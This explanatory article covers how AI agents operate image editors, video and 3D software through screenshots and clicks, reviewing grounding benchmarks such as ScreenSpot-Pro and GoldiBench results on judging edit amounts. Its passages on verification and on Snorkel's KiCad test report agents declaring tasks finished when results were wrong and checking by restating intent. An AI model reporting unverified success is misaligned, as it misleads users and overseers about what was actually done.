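# AI agents in image editors, game engines and other graphical software: what they can see and do, and how people supervise them

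## What happens when a model operates a graphical application?

An AI agent for graphical software does a person's editing work inside an application such as Photoshop (photographs), Premiere (video), Blender (3D scenes) or Unity (games). It uses a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The model has no direct connection to the application. Ordinary software called the harness sends the model screenshots, carries out the clicks and keystrokes it requests, and sends back the next screenshot. An agent is a model running in a loop like this, observing and acting until it stops.

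*Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 300 papers, counts a system as agentic only if the results of its operations influence what the model does next. A model that writes a drawing script in one pass and never receives the rendered picture does not meet this definition, even if the drawing is good.

On 22 October 2024 (the date given in the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*), Anthropic released a model that could use screenshots to move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that it scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, compared with 70–75% for people, and said that it could not yet attempt dragging or zooming. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.4 for the same kind of work, according to its *Computer use* guide. In March 2026 Claude began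 to operate its users' own Macs, and PetaPixel's *‘Claude, Resize These Photos’* covered a demonstration in which it was given a batch of photographs to resize and stamp with a logo. Creative suites have also gained assistants. Photoshop's assistant highlights and activates the tools an edit needs, as Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how* describes. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Adobe expands Photoshop with beta AI assisted editor* that Adobe had added editing by plain-language request and visual markup.

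### The loop

Each turn, the harness captures the screen and usually shrinks the image, because models accept a limited number of pixels. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives limits of 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 million pixels in total for the Claude 4.6 family, and 2,576 and 3.75 million for Opus 4.7. The harness sends the image to the model with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model returns an action and, if the action needs a location, its coordinates in the shrunken image. The harness converts those coordinates to the full-size screen, executes the action, waits briefly for the application to redraw, and captures the screen again. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents on Android devices, uses the same cycle and, as is usual, ends it when the agent declares the task complete or reaches a step limit.

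Researchers call one part of this grounding, which means turning a description such as "the Vignette entry in the menu" into the control's screen coordinates. Grounding is harder when the screenshot is shrunk. When a 3840×2160 display is reduced to a 1280×720 image, every length falls to a third. A 16-pixel checkbox becomes about 5 pixels wide, and a click that is one pixel off in the image lands three pixels off on the screen. At Opus 4.7's limits, the same checkbox would be about 11 pixels wide.

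Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions. They include taking a screenshot, zooming in on one region at full resolution, clicking in several ways, dragging between two points, pressing and releasing the mouse button separately, scrolling, typing, and holding a key down. OpenAI lists nine, including drags that follow a path. Claude often returns a short batch of actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order, stopping at the first failure, and the model receives the results only after the batch ends.

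An agent's record of its earlier steps is also limited. A screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units in which models process input and vendors bill for it), and a request with more than 20 images faces a stricter size limit. With older models, harnesses can drop old screenshots; Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and clearing the rest every 25 turns. For its newest models, it advises using smaller screenshots instead, because removing an old one also invalidates reasoning that the model produced later. Losing old screenshots matters in picture editing, though not in filling in forms, because an agent forty steps into a retouch may no longer have any image of the original photograph.

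### Screen channel and code channel

Everything so far describes the screen channel, in which the agent views screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would. The windows, menus, panels and canvas it clicks on make up the graphical user interface (GUI). In the code channel, the agent bypasses the GUI by writing a script, changing the project file, or calling functions that the application provides. These calls often go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for presenting such functions to a model as tools.

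*ATune* (2026), a method for retouching photographs, edits through the code channel. It maps its temperature and tint controls to settings of the white-balance module in darktable, a free photo editor, and a command-line program renders the result without opening any menus. The mapping must account for the uneven response of darktable's modules. For haze removal, a control value of 0.2 has to set the module's strength to 0.31, and 0.4 has to set it to 0.54.

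An agent that writes code can still be working through the screen channel. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts instead of issuing single clicks, but on a desktop those scripts call a library that moves the mouse and takes screenshots. The application receives the same pointer movements either way, and the model still has to find its targets in a picture. As a rough test, if someone moved a panel to the other side of the window, an agent in the screen channel would have to find its controls again, but one in the code channel would not.

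Some agents that work through the screen also get the accessibility tree, the text description of on-screen controls that an operating system provides for screen readers. It can include a button's name and position, but it usually doesn't describe the photograph open in the window.

### Why an image editor is harder than a web form

A web form suits an agent fairly well because its fields have labels, the underlying page is structured text, and it is usually clear whether a task such as a booking succeeded.

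The largest thing on the screen in a creative application is a canvas, whose contents have no text labels, and many tools appear only as small icons without captions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PSBench*, a set of 600 Photoshop tasks, point to the difficulty of multi-level menus, fine-grained operations and editing in layers, which stack changes on top of the original pixels instead of overwriting them. A model can make the right edit on the wrong layer, sometimes with no visible difference until a later step. Video and animation software adds a timeline, where horizontal position represents time, so a clip placed a few pixels too far right starts late. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CutVerse*, recorded experts doing 186 tasks in media applications such as Premiere Pro and Photoshop, and found that 46% of the operations were on timelines and another 25% on layer and track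 controls. In a 3D view, a single image is not enough to determine depth, so a chair that appears to stand on the floor may be floating in front of it.

The effect of an action can also depend on hidden state that doesn't appear in a screenshot, such as a closed panel, a collapsed group of layers or a selection beyond the edge of the window. *CanvasObs* (2026) tested how much this hinders agents on very large 2D canvases. It gave them the identities of the objects, their relations in the document and the positions of those off screen, and left the editing procedure unchanged. Agents got better at selecting the right object across ten configurations of hidden state. This result is evidence only about selection, which is a step that comes before every edit.

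People find this software hard as well. *TaskLens* (2025) lists the crowded interface, thin guidance and specialist vocabulary as long-standing obstacles for beginners. But beginners have the advantage of being able to look at the picture and dislike it, which helps because the software doesn't show an error message when an edit turns a portrait orange.

### One edit, turn by turn

Suppose someone opens a photograph in GIMP, a free image editor, and asks an agent in the screen channel to "warm this photo and darken the corners".

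The first screenshot shows the photo with a row of menus above it. The model has to connect "warm" with the Color Temperature tool in GIMP's Colors menu, and "darken the corners" with Vignette, which is under Filters, then Light and Shadow. It clicks Colors, receives a screenshot of the open menu, clicks Color Temperature, and receives a screenshot of a dialog. The edit can already fail at **finding the control**. The click may land on a neighbouring entry, or the right dialog may open on the wrong layer. A person watching could point to the tool, or open it and let the model continue.

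The second place an agent can fail is in **judging the amount**. The dialog has a field for the intended temperature, but the request contained no number. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of edits in GIMP, Blender and three other applications, separates two skills that earlier tests had mixed. Operation is carrying out an edit whose tools and values are already given. Effect judgement is deciding which tools, and how much of each, will produce a requested look. Ordinary requests nearly always need both. In two online communities where people ask for photo edits, 99% and 100% of the requests named no tool, counting only those on which the two language models that labelled them agreed. Ai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ProSoftArena*, saw the same weakness in design work, where agents struggled to turn a wish for a "warm and inviting" logo into concrete steps. The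 person who asked for the edit can help most easily at this point, by giving a number or a reference picture.

The next step is **making the gesture**. The agent can mostly avoid this by typing the temperature into its field, and the vignette's radius and softness are numbers too. If it drags a slider instead, it has to press on the handle, move the right distance and release on the right pixel, and any error it makes on a shrunken 4K screenshot is three times as large on the real screen. Darkening the corners by hand with a soft brush offers no typed alternative, and neither does drawing a curve, which *ProSoftArena* lists among the movements that agents could not control finely enough. A person can make those strokes and then return control of the mouse to the agent.

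After the agent confirms both dialogs, it receives a last screenshot, but it may still **not notice that the result is wrong**. Skin may have turned orange, or the corners black where the user wanted them dim. If the agent doesn't check the result, the user has to. Anthropic says Claude sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without checking, and suggests a prompt that makes it examine a screenshot after every step. Yang and colleagues observed something similar in the code channel in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the right tools but misjudged how much to apply them. They could render up to four attempts but stopped after the first in at least 99.8% of cases.

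Supervision covers everything a person does to direct, watch, interrupt, correct and check an agent. The user can follow the agent's work through the trace, a record of its plans, actions, explanations and screenshots. The agent may pause to ask permission before it takes an action (an approval prompt), or the person may take the mouse and keyboard for part of the task (a takeover). A model can send several actions in one turn, so a click, a typed value and the Return key can complete an edit before the turn ends. Anthropic therefore tells developers to put any confirmation before each action, not before each turn. Even then, approval prompts don't suit graphical work well, because a request to click OK looks the same whether a vignette is tasteful or pitch black, and the person has to inspect the preview anyway.

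Someone doing this edit by hand would open the same dialogs, but they would watch the photograph warm as they dragged the slider, go a little too far, come back and let go, all within a couple of seconds and probably without reading the number. An agent sees a still picture before and after each gesture and makes its corrections between gestures. Anthropic in 2024 likened this view of the screen to a flipbook. The experts in *CutVerse* averaged 23.8 interactions a minute, or one every two and a half seconds, and that count doesn't include the looking they did while the mouse was moving. Anthropic's separate press and release commands would in principle let a model hold a slider, take a screenshot, adjust and then release. But each screenshot requires a full round trip to the model, and Anthropic still lists latency among the tool's limitations.

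### Two readings of "as humans do"

People who say that agents use software as humans do may mean that agents get the same results or that they work by the same method. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the other.

Yang and colleagues gave the starting images of *PSBench* to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a model that generates an edited picture directly, without opening Photoshop. *PSBench* uses a second model as a judge to score the results. The image generator passed 86–96% of the hard tasks, depending on the judge, while the benchmark's own reference results passed 93–97%. By appearance alone, this is close to human work. But the outputs are new pictures that resemble edits, so a retoucher who received one would have no vignette setting to soften and no guarantee that the face still consists of the pixels the camera recorded.

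Anthropic's stated aim in 2024 was for Claude to take existing programs and "simply use them as a person would". *CutVerse* requires this of agents, which may not call the application's functions and have only the mouse, the keyboard and what the screen shows. The requirement is right where an application offers no other means of control. Insisting on it for its own sake is odd, because even a flawless agent working through the screen would, unlike a person, see only still images.

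*GoldiBench* uses a standard in between, which is probably the most useful one for a person who wants an edit done. Its evaluator reads the tool settings from the project file, renders them again and compares the picture with a known target. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent clicked through menus or wrote a list of settings. Pasting in a finished picture fails, because the result has to exist as settings that the application can render.

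## Can models find the right control on a crowded screen?

As of late 2026, the best models can find most controls visible on a screen, even in software as dense as Photoshop or AutoCAD. Small icons without captions have been much harder for models to find than text, and models sometimes return a location for a control that isn't on the screen. A high score for finding controls only weakly predicts whether an agent will finish the job.

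### Scoring a click and training for it

In a grounding test, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "delete file or folder", and returns the coordinates of one point. Under the usual rule, stated in *GUI-Libra* (2026), the answer is correct if the point falls inside a box that an annotator has drawn around the right control. Nobody carries out the click, so the score doesn't measure what would have happened next.

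The rule slightly undercounts correct clicks. Many interfaces offer one action in two places, such as a checkbox and the label beside it, and a click on the label scores zero even though it ticks the box. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) audited 11 models on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens, and checked what each rejected click would have done. Counting the clicks that would have worked raised scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Leading models score 93–96% there, and a new model's reported lead is typically about a point, so a correction of this size could cancel many of the reported advances.

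Training data for grounding consist mostly of screenshots paired with short descriptions of controls and the controls' positions. In supervised training, developers adjust the model until it reproduces the positions. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes its own clicks and is trained to favour those that earn a reward, typically for landing on the target. The amount of data varies widely. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) used 18,500 curated samples, while an earlier model, UGround, used about 10 million, but GUI-Spotlight started from a model that already specialised in interfaces.

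It isn't clear how much special training still adds. *BiGrounder* (2026) trained models to find the control that matches an instruction, and the instruction that matches a control, using 100,000 supervised examples and then 10,000 for reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, on professional software from 65.2% to 65.7%. The small gain suggests that the general model could already do most of what the training taught. In *Computer Use Agents*, an industry analyst's test on 100 desktop screenshots, Arslan found that the general Qwen3-VL models reached about 90%, while the specialist UI-TARS reached about 38%.

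### What shrinking does to an icon

When the harness scales a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, a toolbar icon 24 pixels square shrinks to 8 pixels square. Two icons that differ only by a small notch or arrowhead may then look the same, and a click aimed at the icon's centre misses if it is off by more than 4 pixels in the shrunken image.

A model can miss a control because it didn't recognise it, or because it recognised it but clicked inaccurately. In *SeeClick* (2024), which introduced the original ScreenSpot benchmark of everyday interfaces, most wrong clicks landed near the target, which suggests inaccurate clicking. I expect failed recognition to cause a larger share of misses in a program with two hundred unlabelled buttons.

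The target's size matters in either case. The 24-pixel icon covers about 0.007% of a 3840×2160 screen. *Seg2Click* (2026) trains models to mark every pixel where a click would work, instead of naming a single point. Its 9-billion-parameter model was more accurate than its 0.8-billion-parameter model by 13.9 points on targets covering 0.01% of the screenshot or less, but by only 4.6 points on those covering more than 0.1%.

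### ScreenSpot-Pro

Most of the evidence on professional software comes from one benchmark, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited people with at least five years' experience in an application and gave them a capture tool that ran silently while they worked. When the expert pressed a key, the tool froze the screen so that they could draw a box around a control and write an instruction for it. At least two annotators reviewed each item. The benchmark contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, and covers three operating systems and 23 professional applications, including Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator, Blender, Unreal Engine and DaVinci Resolve.

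The average target takes up 0.07% of the screenshot, against 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. *FocusUI* (2026) reports an average screenshot size of 3267×1727 pixels, so a typical target has about the area of a 63-pixel square. The experts had turned off display scaling, which enlarges everything on a high-resolution monitor, and those with two monitors captured both at once. Targets would therefore be somewhat easier to find on many people's screens.

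When the benchmark appeared in January 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, found 18.9% of the targets, and GPT-4o found 0.8%. By February 2026, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch post for that model, reports the highest score found for 2026, 92.7% without cropping or zooming tools. The same table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.9% and Claude Fable 5, tested in a version with fewer safeguards, at 87.3%. OpenAI measured these three scores itself, and newer models may have been trained on parts of the benchmark because it has been public since early 2025.

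An overall score can hide a large gap between a model's scores on text targets and on icons. Li and colleagues count a target as an icon only if it has no text beside it, and 37.4% of the targets meet that definition. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) gives the same text and icon breakdown for Anthropic's first computer-use model.

| Model | Creative, text | Creative, icons | Office, text | Office, icons | Source |
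|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 28.8% | 2.8% | 33.9% | 5.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Computer Use | 25.9% | 3.4% | 30.1% | 16.3% | *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 65.2% | 18.2% | 81.4% | 39.6% | *POINTS-GUI-G* |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 66.2% | 33.6% | 88.7% | 62.3% | *POINTS-GUI-G* |

A model can find a text target by reading, but to find an icon it has to know what the picture means. Li and colleagues note that professional applications are designed for users who already know the icons, and that these icons are rare in the web data most models train on. That would also explain why models find icons less accurately in creative software than in office software, since pictures of Word's toolbar are common online.

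OpenAI doesn't break down Astra's score this way, but a total of 92.7% means Astra missed about 115 targets. Even if all of them were icons, Astra would have found roughly 80% of the icons, far more than any model in the table.

There seems to be no human baseline for grounding. Li and colleagues compared models only with one another. The 72.36% human score often shown beside agents' scores comes from OSWorld and is for whole tasks, as *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) explains. An expert would presumably score close to 100% in an application they use daily, but a beginner looking for an unlabelled Photoshop tool might well do worse than Astra.

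### Looking twice before clicking

If shrinking the screenshot causes the trouble, cropping the original may help. Li and colleagues tried this in several ways with OS-Atlas-7B. In their simplest method, ReGround, the model guesses the location on the full screenshot, then guesses again on a 1024×1024 piece cut from the original image around the first guess. This raised accuracy from 18.9% to 40.2% with no new training. Another method, which halved the width and height of the view around each successive guess three times, reached 31.9%.

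The crop has to be the right size. With 512×512 crops, ReGround scored only 25.1%, because a model that sees a small patch of toolbar has less context for identifying the toolbar. A bad first guess is worse, because the crop can miss the target. When asked to delete a file, ReGround first clicked so far from the file window that the crop left out the right button, and it then chose a tab in a code editor in the background.

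ScreenSeekeR, the most elaborate method in the same study, gets around this by using a second model, GPT-4o, to predict where the control should be. GPT-4o proposes likely areas and neighbouring controls (a "new" button is often near a "delete" button), and OS-Atlas marks their positions on the screenshot. Each candidate area gets points for the marks it contains, with 1 point for a mark at the centre, about 0.25 for one at the middle of an edge and about 0.06 for one in a corner. The search starts with the highest-scoring area and repeats the process on smaller crops until GPT-4o accepts a result. This reached 48.1%, even though GPT-4o on its own could hardly hit any targets, so a model can evidently predict where a button should be without being able to point at it accurately.

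Cropping also helps newer models. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) introduced an adaptive cropping method in November that raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.8% to 68.7%. Its accuracy on icons rose from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software and from 14.1% to 40.6% in CAD (technical drawing) software. ReGround had raised OS-Atlas's icon accuracy only from 4.0% to 15.1%. One possible explanation is that enlarging an icon helps only if the model can already interpret it, and that Qwen3-VL could interpret more icons than OS-Atlas.

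*MHVF* (2026) collects published results for such methods. The highest is 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with successively tighter crops. The results come from studies with different set-ups, so they don't show how much the cropping contributed to that score. But Astra scored higher without tools, which suggests that cropping is becoming less necessary for the strongest models.

Looking three times per click is slower because it takes three model calls instead of one, or 120 instead of 40 for an edit with 40 clicks. An agent can save time by zooming only when a target is small or its first guess looks doubtful, which Anthropic's zoom action allows.

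### What the accessibility tree leaves out

An agent that can read the accessibility tree can avoid much of this work for ordinary buttons, because the tree supplies their names and positions as text. This helped a great deal when models were bad at reading screens. *WinClick* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, working from images alone, hit 35.5% of the desktop text targets in the ScreenSpot benchmark and 12.9% of the desktop icons.

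The accessibility tree contains only what the application reports to the operating system. Standard buttons and menus come from toolkits that report them automatically. But an application draws its canvas as a single picture, so unless its programmers write a separate description of the contents, the tree has one entry for the whole image. Clips and keyframes on a timeline are often custom drawings too, so the tree may show an agent that there is a timeline but not where any clip begins. Blender also draws its own buttons and menus, so even these may be missing from the tree.

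A 3D view is also hard to describe, because objects change position on the screen when the camera moves and can cover one another. A useful description would have to be recalculated constantly from the scene.

Programmers could fix some of this by having an editing program give agents the list of clips and start times it already stores. *CanvasObs* found that agents selected objects more accurately when they had this kind of information. A photograph has no comparable list. A person's left eyelid is just a group of pixels in the file, so an agent asked to brighten it has to find it by looking.

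### Settings that change out of sight

Sometimes the screenshot doesn't show the information an agent needs. In Photoshop, a lasso tool can still have a 40-pixel feather set from an earlier job, which softens the edge of any new selection. The setting appears only while that tool is active, so an agent that switches to the lasso and immediately draws a selection may not notice the feather until it fills the area and gets a blurred edge.

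Hidden state also makes it harder to tell whether an action worked. Suppose an agent clicks a switch and the next screenshot looks the same as the last. The click may have missed, or it may have changed a setting whose effect isn't visible yet. In the second case, clicking again would undo the change. To find out which happened, the agent has to open the relevant panel and read the value, which takes at least one more step. The agents in *CutVerse* also repeated clicks and misread icons.

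Arslan found that dense screens and targets that depend on the state of the interface were the hardest for most models. *Desktop-Delta Bench* lists failure to recover hidden state among the documented problems on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long professional tasks with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours.

When a panel is closed, the right answer to "click the feather setting" may be that the setting isn't on screen. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test this because every instruction has a target. OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, includes 54 items with no target. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), the NorthCUA-Pro model found 91.7% of visible targets but declined only 75.9% of the absent ones. An agent that gets coordinates for a missing control will probably click on whatever is at that location.

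### Does good grounding lead to finished work?

Poor grounding can ruin a task. If a model had a 92.7% chance of hitting each target and could not correct a miss, it would complete a ten-click task 47% of the time. Real agents do better than this because they can see many of their misses and try again, and because most controls are easier to hit than those in ScreenSpot-Pro.

High grounding scores don't reliably carry over to completing whole tasks. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that hit 97.5% of the desktop text targets and 82.2% of the desktop icons in ScreenSpot. On OSWorld, working from screenshots, it completed 20.7% of tasks when allowed 15 steps and 27.5% when allowed 50.

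*Surfer 2* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect, because it compares three grounding models in an otherwise identical agent. The agent's success rates on OSWorld were 56.9%, 58.4% and 60.1%. This supports the paper's conclusion that accurate grounding matters, but a spread of 3.2 points leaves most of the failures unexplained. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the share of missed targets on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two thirds, while the partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. This comparison is only suggestive, because much else changed between the two models.

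*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents fail, and found that click mistakes were still among the causes. An agent that clicks the right slider must also judge how far to move it for the intended effect, which *GoldiBench* tests.

Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* describes in detail how an agent failed in professional software, mostly for reasons other than poor aim. Snorkel sells data and ran the test itself, publishing the results on its own blog, and it has a commercial interest in finding gaps that more data might fill. The test is small but well specified. Practising electrical engineers wrote 25 tasks in KiCad, a free program for designing circuits, and a second engineer checked each one. The task writers aimed for tasks they could finish themselves in about 50 steps, and the agent was allowed 150. A program then compared the saved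 circuit with the correct one.

Snorkel's results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, except for one run by Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents fully completed four of the 25 tasks, each of which required changing only one component in an existing drawing. They completed none of the 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch. Sixteen runs reached the step limit, and in five the agent said it had finished when the result was wrong. Both models are considerably older than those with the best grounding scores, so the pass rate isn't a reliable measure of current agents.

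Of the errors that Snorkel catalogued, 40% concerned planning, 22% perception and 19% inefficient navigation. In 76% of failed runs, the agent kept zooming in and out of KiCad's drawing and lost components off the edge of the view, when pressing the Home key once would have fitted everything on the screen. In 84% of failed runs, it lost time starting the program or getting back from the wrong editor, which could take 25 to 70 turns. Snorkel raised the limit to 500 steps for two unfinished runs, and both still failed.

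Some of the wrong results were easy to catch. In one run, the agent reported a complete loop of components although one of them was unconnected. In another, it typed a resistor's value as "2.80kOhm" where KiCad expected "2.8k", and reported success. Snorkel found that the agent usually checked its work by restating what it had meant to do, without looking at the screen. An asterisk in the title bar, for example, showed when the file had unsaved changes.

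## Can models judge what an edit looks like?

As of November 2026, the strongest models get about halfway to a target look on average when they know which tools to use. They rarely compare their result with the target unless the harness makes them. Most of the evidence comes from *GoldiBench*, in which Yang and colleagues tested 25 models on edits with a known answer.

### How GoldiBench measures the amount

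A request such as "make it warmer" has no single right answer, so the result is hard to score. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agent a picture to match. They built 100 tasks in each of five free applications: GIMP, Blender, darktable and RawTherapee (both for photographs), and Inkscape (for vector drawings). For each task, a language model received a start image and wrote a hidden program of one to five edits, with a plausible range for every setting. Software then picked values within those ranges and rendered the target image. Any permitted combination of settings passes if the resulting image is close enough to the target, even if the settings differ from the hidden ones.

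Only 619 of 7,093 candidate tasks survived the checks. The edit had to fail if any step was left out. The hidden program had to pass at 0.9 and 1.1 times its strength and fail at 0.5 and 1.5 times. An agent therefore can't pass by making a small, sensible adjustment to every picture.

Each task comes in three versions. In the values-given version, the agent receives the tools and every setting and only has to enter them. In the tools-only version, it sees the target and the names of the tools but has to work out the settings. In the goal-only version, it sees the target and must also choose the tools from a library of 7 to 11 operations. An agent in the code channel writes a list of settings and can render its work up to four times. An agent working on screen operates the real application for up to 100 steps, on the 426 tasks the interface can reproduce.

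The score rests on CIEDE2000, a formula from 2001 for how different two colours look to people. It describes each colour by its lightness, its strength and its hue, and takes the difference on each scale. It then weights the differences by how sensitive people are to them in that region of colour, and combines them into one number, written ΔE. Identical colours get 0, and a ΔE of about 1 is close to the smallest difference most people can see. *GoldiBench* averages ΔE over the picture and compares what remains with what there was to begin with:

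closeness = 1 − ΔE(result, target) / ΔE(start, target)

An unchanged picture scores 0 for closeness, a perfect match scores 1, and an edit that moves the picture away from the target scores below 0. To pass, a result needs a closeness of at least 0.75 and a ΔE from the target of at most 4.

Suppose the start image is 10 from the target. A result 4 away has a closeness of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 and fails, while a result 2 away has a closeness of 0.8 and passes. The second condition, that the result be no more than 4 from the target, matters for larger edits. If the start is 30 away and the result is 6 away, the closeness is again 0.8, but the result fails because it exceeds the limit of 4. Closeness is the stricter condition whenever the start is less than 16 from the target, as it is in most tasks. In RawTherapee the median start is 7.7 away, so the result of a typical task has to come within about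 1.9.

That standard is demanding, and little human judgement supports it so far. One rater, who was not a professional colourist, judged 913 results. A closeness of 0.71 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.83) best separated the results this rater accepted from the rest, but the rater also rejected three of the 15 exact matches. Without the closeness condition, the best tools-only score rises to 46% in code and 61% on screen, but about a third of edits made at half or one and a half times the right strength also pass.

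### What happens when the values are missing

The table gives pass rates from Yang and colleagues for six of the 25 models, averaged over the five applications. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

| Model | Code, values given | Code, tools only | Code, goal only | Screen, values given | Screen, tools only | Screen, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
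| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 86.6% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.1% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 60.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13.4% | 6.8% | 98.8% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 19.0% | 13.4% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 17.8% |

In code, every model with at least 4 billion parameters passed 99–100% of tasks when it had the values. Without them, the best pass rate was 19% in code and 33% on screen. Some failed edits still brought the picture closer to the target. With tools only, mean closeness in code was 0.50 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.45 for Opus 5.5. With the goal only, eleven of the twelve open models (which anyone can download and run) had negative mean closeness in code, so on average a user would have been better off with the untouched picture.

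The averages also overstate how well the models edit photographs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 65% of the tools-only tasks in Inkscape, where the edits apply blurs, shadows and colour changes to flat drawings. In each of the other four applications, no model passed more than 12% in code.

Larger models improved at operation more than at judgement, although the evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. On screen, the pass rate of the OpenCUA agents rose from about 12% at 7B to 16% at 72B with values given, and stayed below 1% with tools only. But these agents usually failed even when they were told the values, so they had little chance to show good judgement. The comparison is fairer in the code channel, where models from 4B up operate the software almost perfectly and any remaining failures come from the choice of values. There, the tools-only pass rate rose by about six points between Qwen3.5-4B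 and Qwen3.5-397B, a hundredfold increase in size.

### Why did GPT-6.1 Sol do better on screen?

GPT-6.1 Sol passed more tools-only tasks on screen than in code, which is odd because it handled the screen less reliably. In GIMP it often applied an edit twice, and in Inkscape it sometimes got stuck in dialogs until it ran out of steps. Yang and colleagues did not test an explanation for the result.

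The gain came from photographs and 3D scenes. Scores rose from 9% to 25% in RawTherapee, from 11% to 30% in GIMP and from 6% to 27% in Blender. All 100 tasks in these three applications were available on both channels, so easier tasks can't explain the difference. In Inkscape, scores on the two channels were about the same, at 64% and 65%.

The most likely explanation is that an agent working on screen sees the edited image in the next screenshot after each setting, and can adjust the value before it finishes. When it worked in code, GPT-6.1 Sol could also have looked again, but it stopped after the first render every time.

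Opus 5.5 complicates this account, because it also received a screenshot after each turn but did no better on screen than in code. Perhaps it entered its values and moved on without adjusting them. The two models also ran in different harnesses. Opus 5.5 used its own computer-use tool, while GPT-6.1 Sol used a general one that turns its code into mouse and keyboard actions. Counting how often each model changed a value after seeing its effect would do much to settle the question.

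### Seeing the difference and checking the result

A model could get the amount wrong because it doesn't know what the tools do, can't see how the two images differ, or doesn't look at its result. Yang and colleagues tested these possibilities by adding one kind of help at a time to the tools-only tasks.

Unfamiliarity with the tools explains little of the models' difficulty. Giving them the application's full manual made no significant difference for any group. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 17% to 24% with a reference card for each tool, and to 25% with measurements of what each setting did to the start image. Opus 5.5 showed no significant gain from either, and the open models' edits ended up further from the target.

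Giving the models summary figures for how the target image differed from the starting image helped far more. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 17% to 47%, Opus 5.5 from 13% to 34%, and the open models from 6% to 15%. Evidently they could turn a measured colour shift into tool settings at least some of the time. The open models did not improve significantly when they received the same information as an image mapping the difference in each colour channel. Nobody tested the two closed models with that image, so it is unknown whether they could have read it.

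Earlier, the strongest models had usually stopped after one render, accepting results with a median colour difference (ΔE) of 5 to 7.5 from the target. In the last test, the models had to use all four rounds, and they saw each result but no measurements.

| Tools only, in code | Open models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 5.6% | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| Four forced rounds | 8.2% | 29.8% | 50.4% |
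| Four forced rounds, with ΔE to the target after each | 13.2% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Yang and colleagues say the main bottleneck is seeing the difference. That fits the open models, which gained much more from measurements than from extra looks. For the closed models, failing to check seems to matter about as much. In the four forced rounds, GPT-6.1 Sol had only pictures but did roughly as well as it did with measurements. So it could see enough of the remaining error to correct much of it, but in normal runs it stopped before trying.

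Extra rounds also let a model learn how strongly a tool affects a particular picture, which is different from seeing better. This probably explains only part of the gain, because giving GPT-6.1 Sol measurements of each tool's effect had raised its pass rate by just 8 points. Luck explains even less, since a random search with the same four renders passed 3–6% of tasks, even though it was given its distance from the target each time. More reasoning may substitute for some of the viewing of renders, because Opus 5.5 passed 31% of a smaller set of tasks at its maximum reasoning effort.

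GPT-6.1 Sol still failed half its tasks after four looks. It passed more when it was also told its distance from the target, which suggests that imprecise vision causes some of those failures. Models also have difficulty choosing tools. Given only the goal, none passed more than 37% of tasks, even when told its distance from the target after each round.

A harness can enforce this kind of comparison with only a few more renders and model calls. But a *GoldiBench* agent has the exact finished picture to compare with, and most clients have only a description. Even a client who supplies a reference photograph will usually send one of a different scene, so software can't subtract one picture from the other. The generated tasks are also all global edits to a single image, so they don't test whether an agent can select the right area first.

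### Earlier tests of fine vision

Researchers had found that models were weak at visual comparison well before they tested it in editing software. *BLINK* (2024) collected 14 kinds of visual problem that people solve almost at a glance, such as which of two points is closer to the camera, or which of two surfaces is darker. People averaged 95.7%, while GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored 51.3%. Guessing would have scored about 38%. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), researchers asked models whether two circles overlapped. Accuracy fell as the circles came closer together, and GPT-4o made mistakes even when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius.

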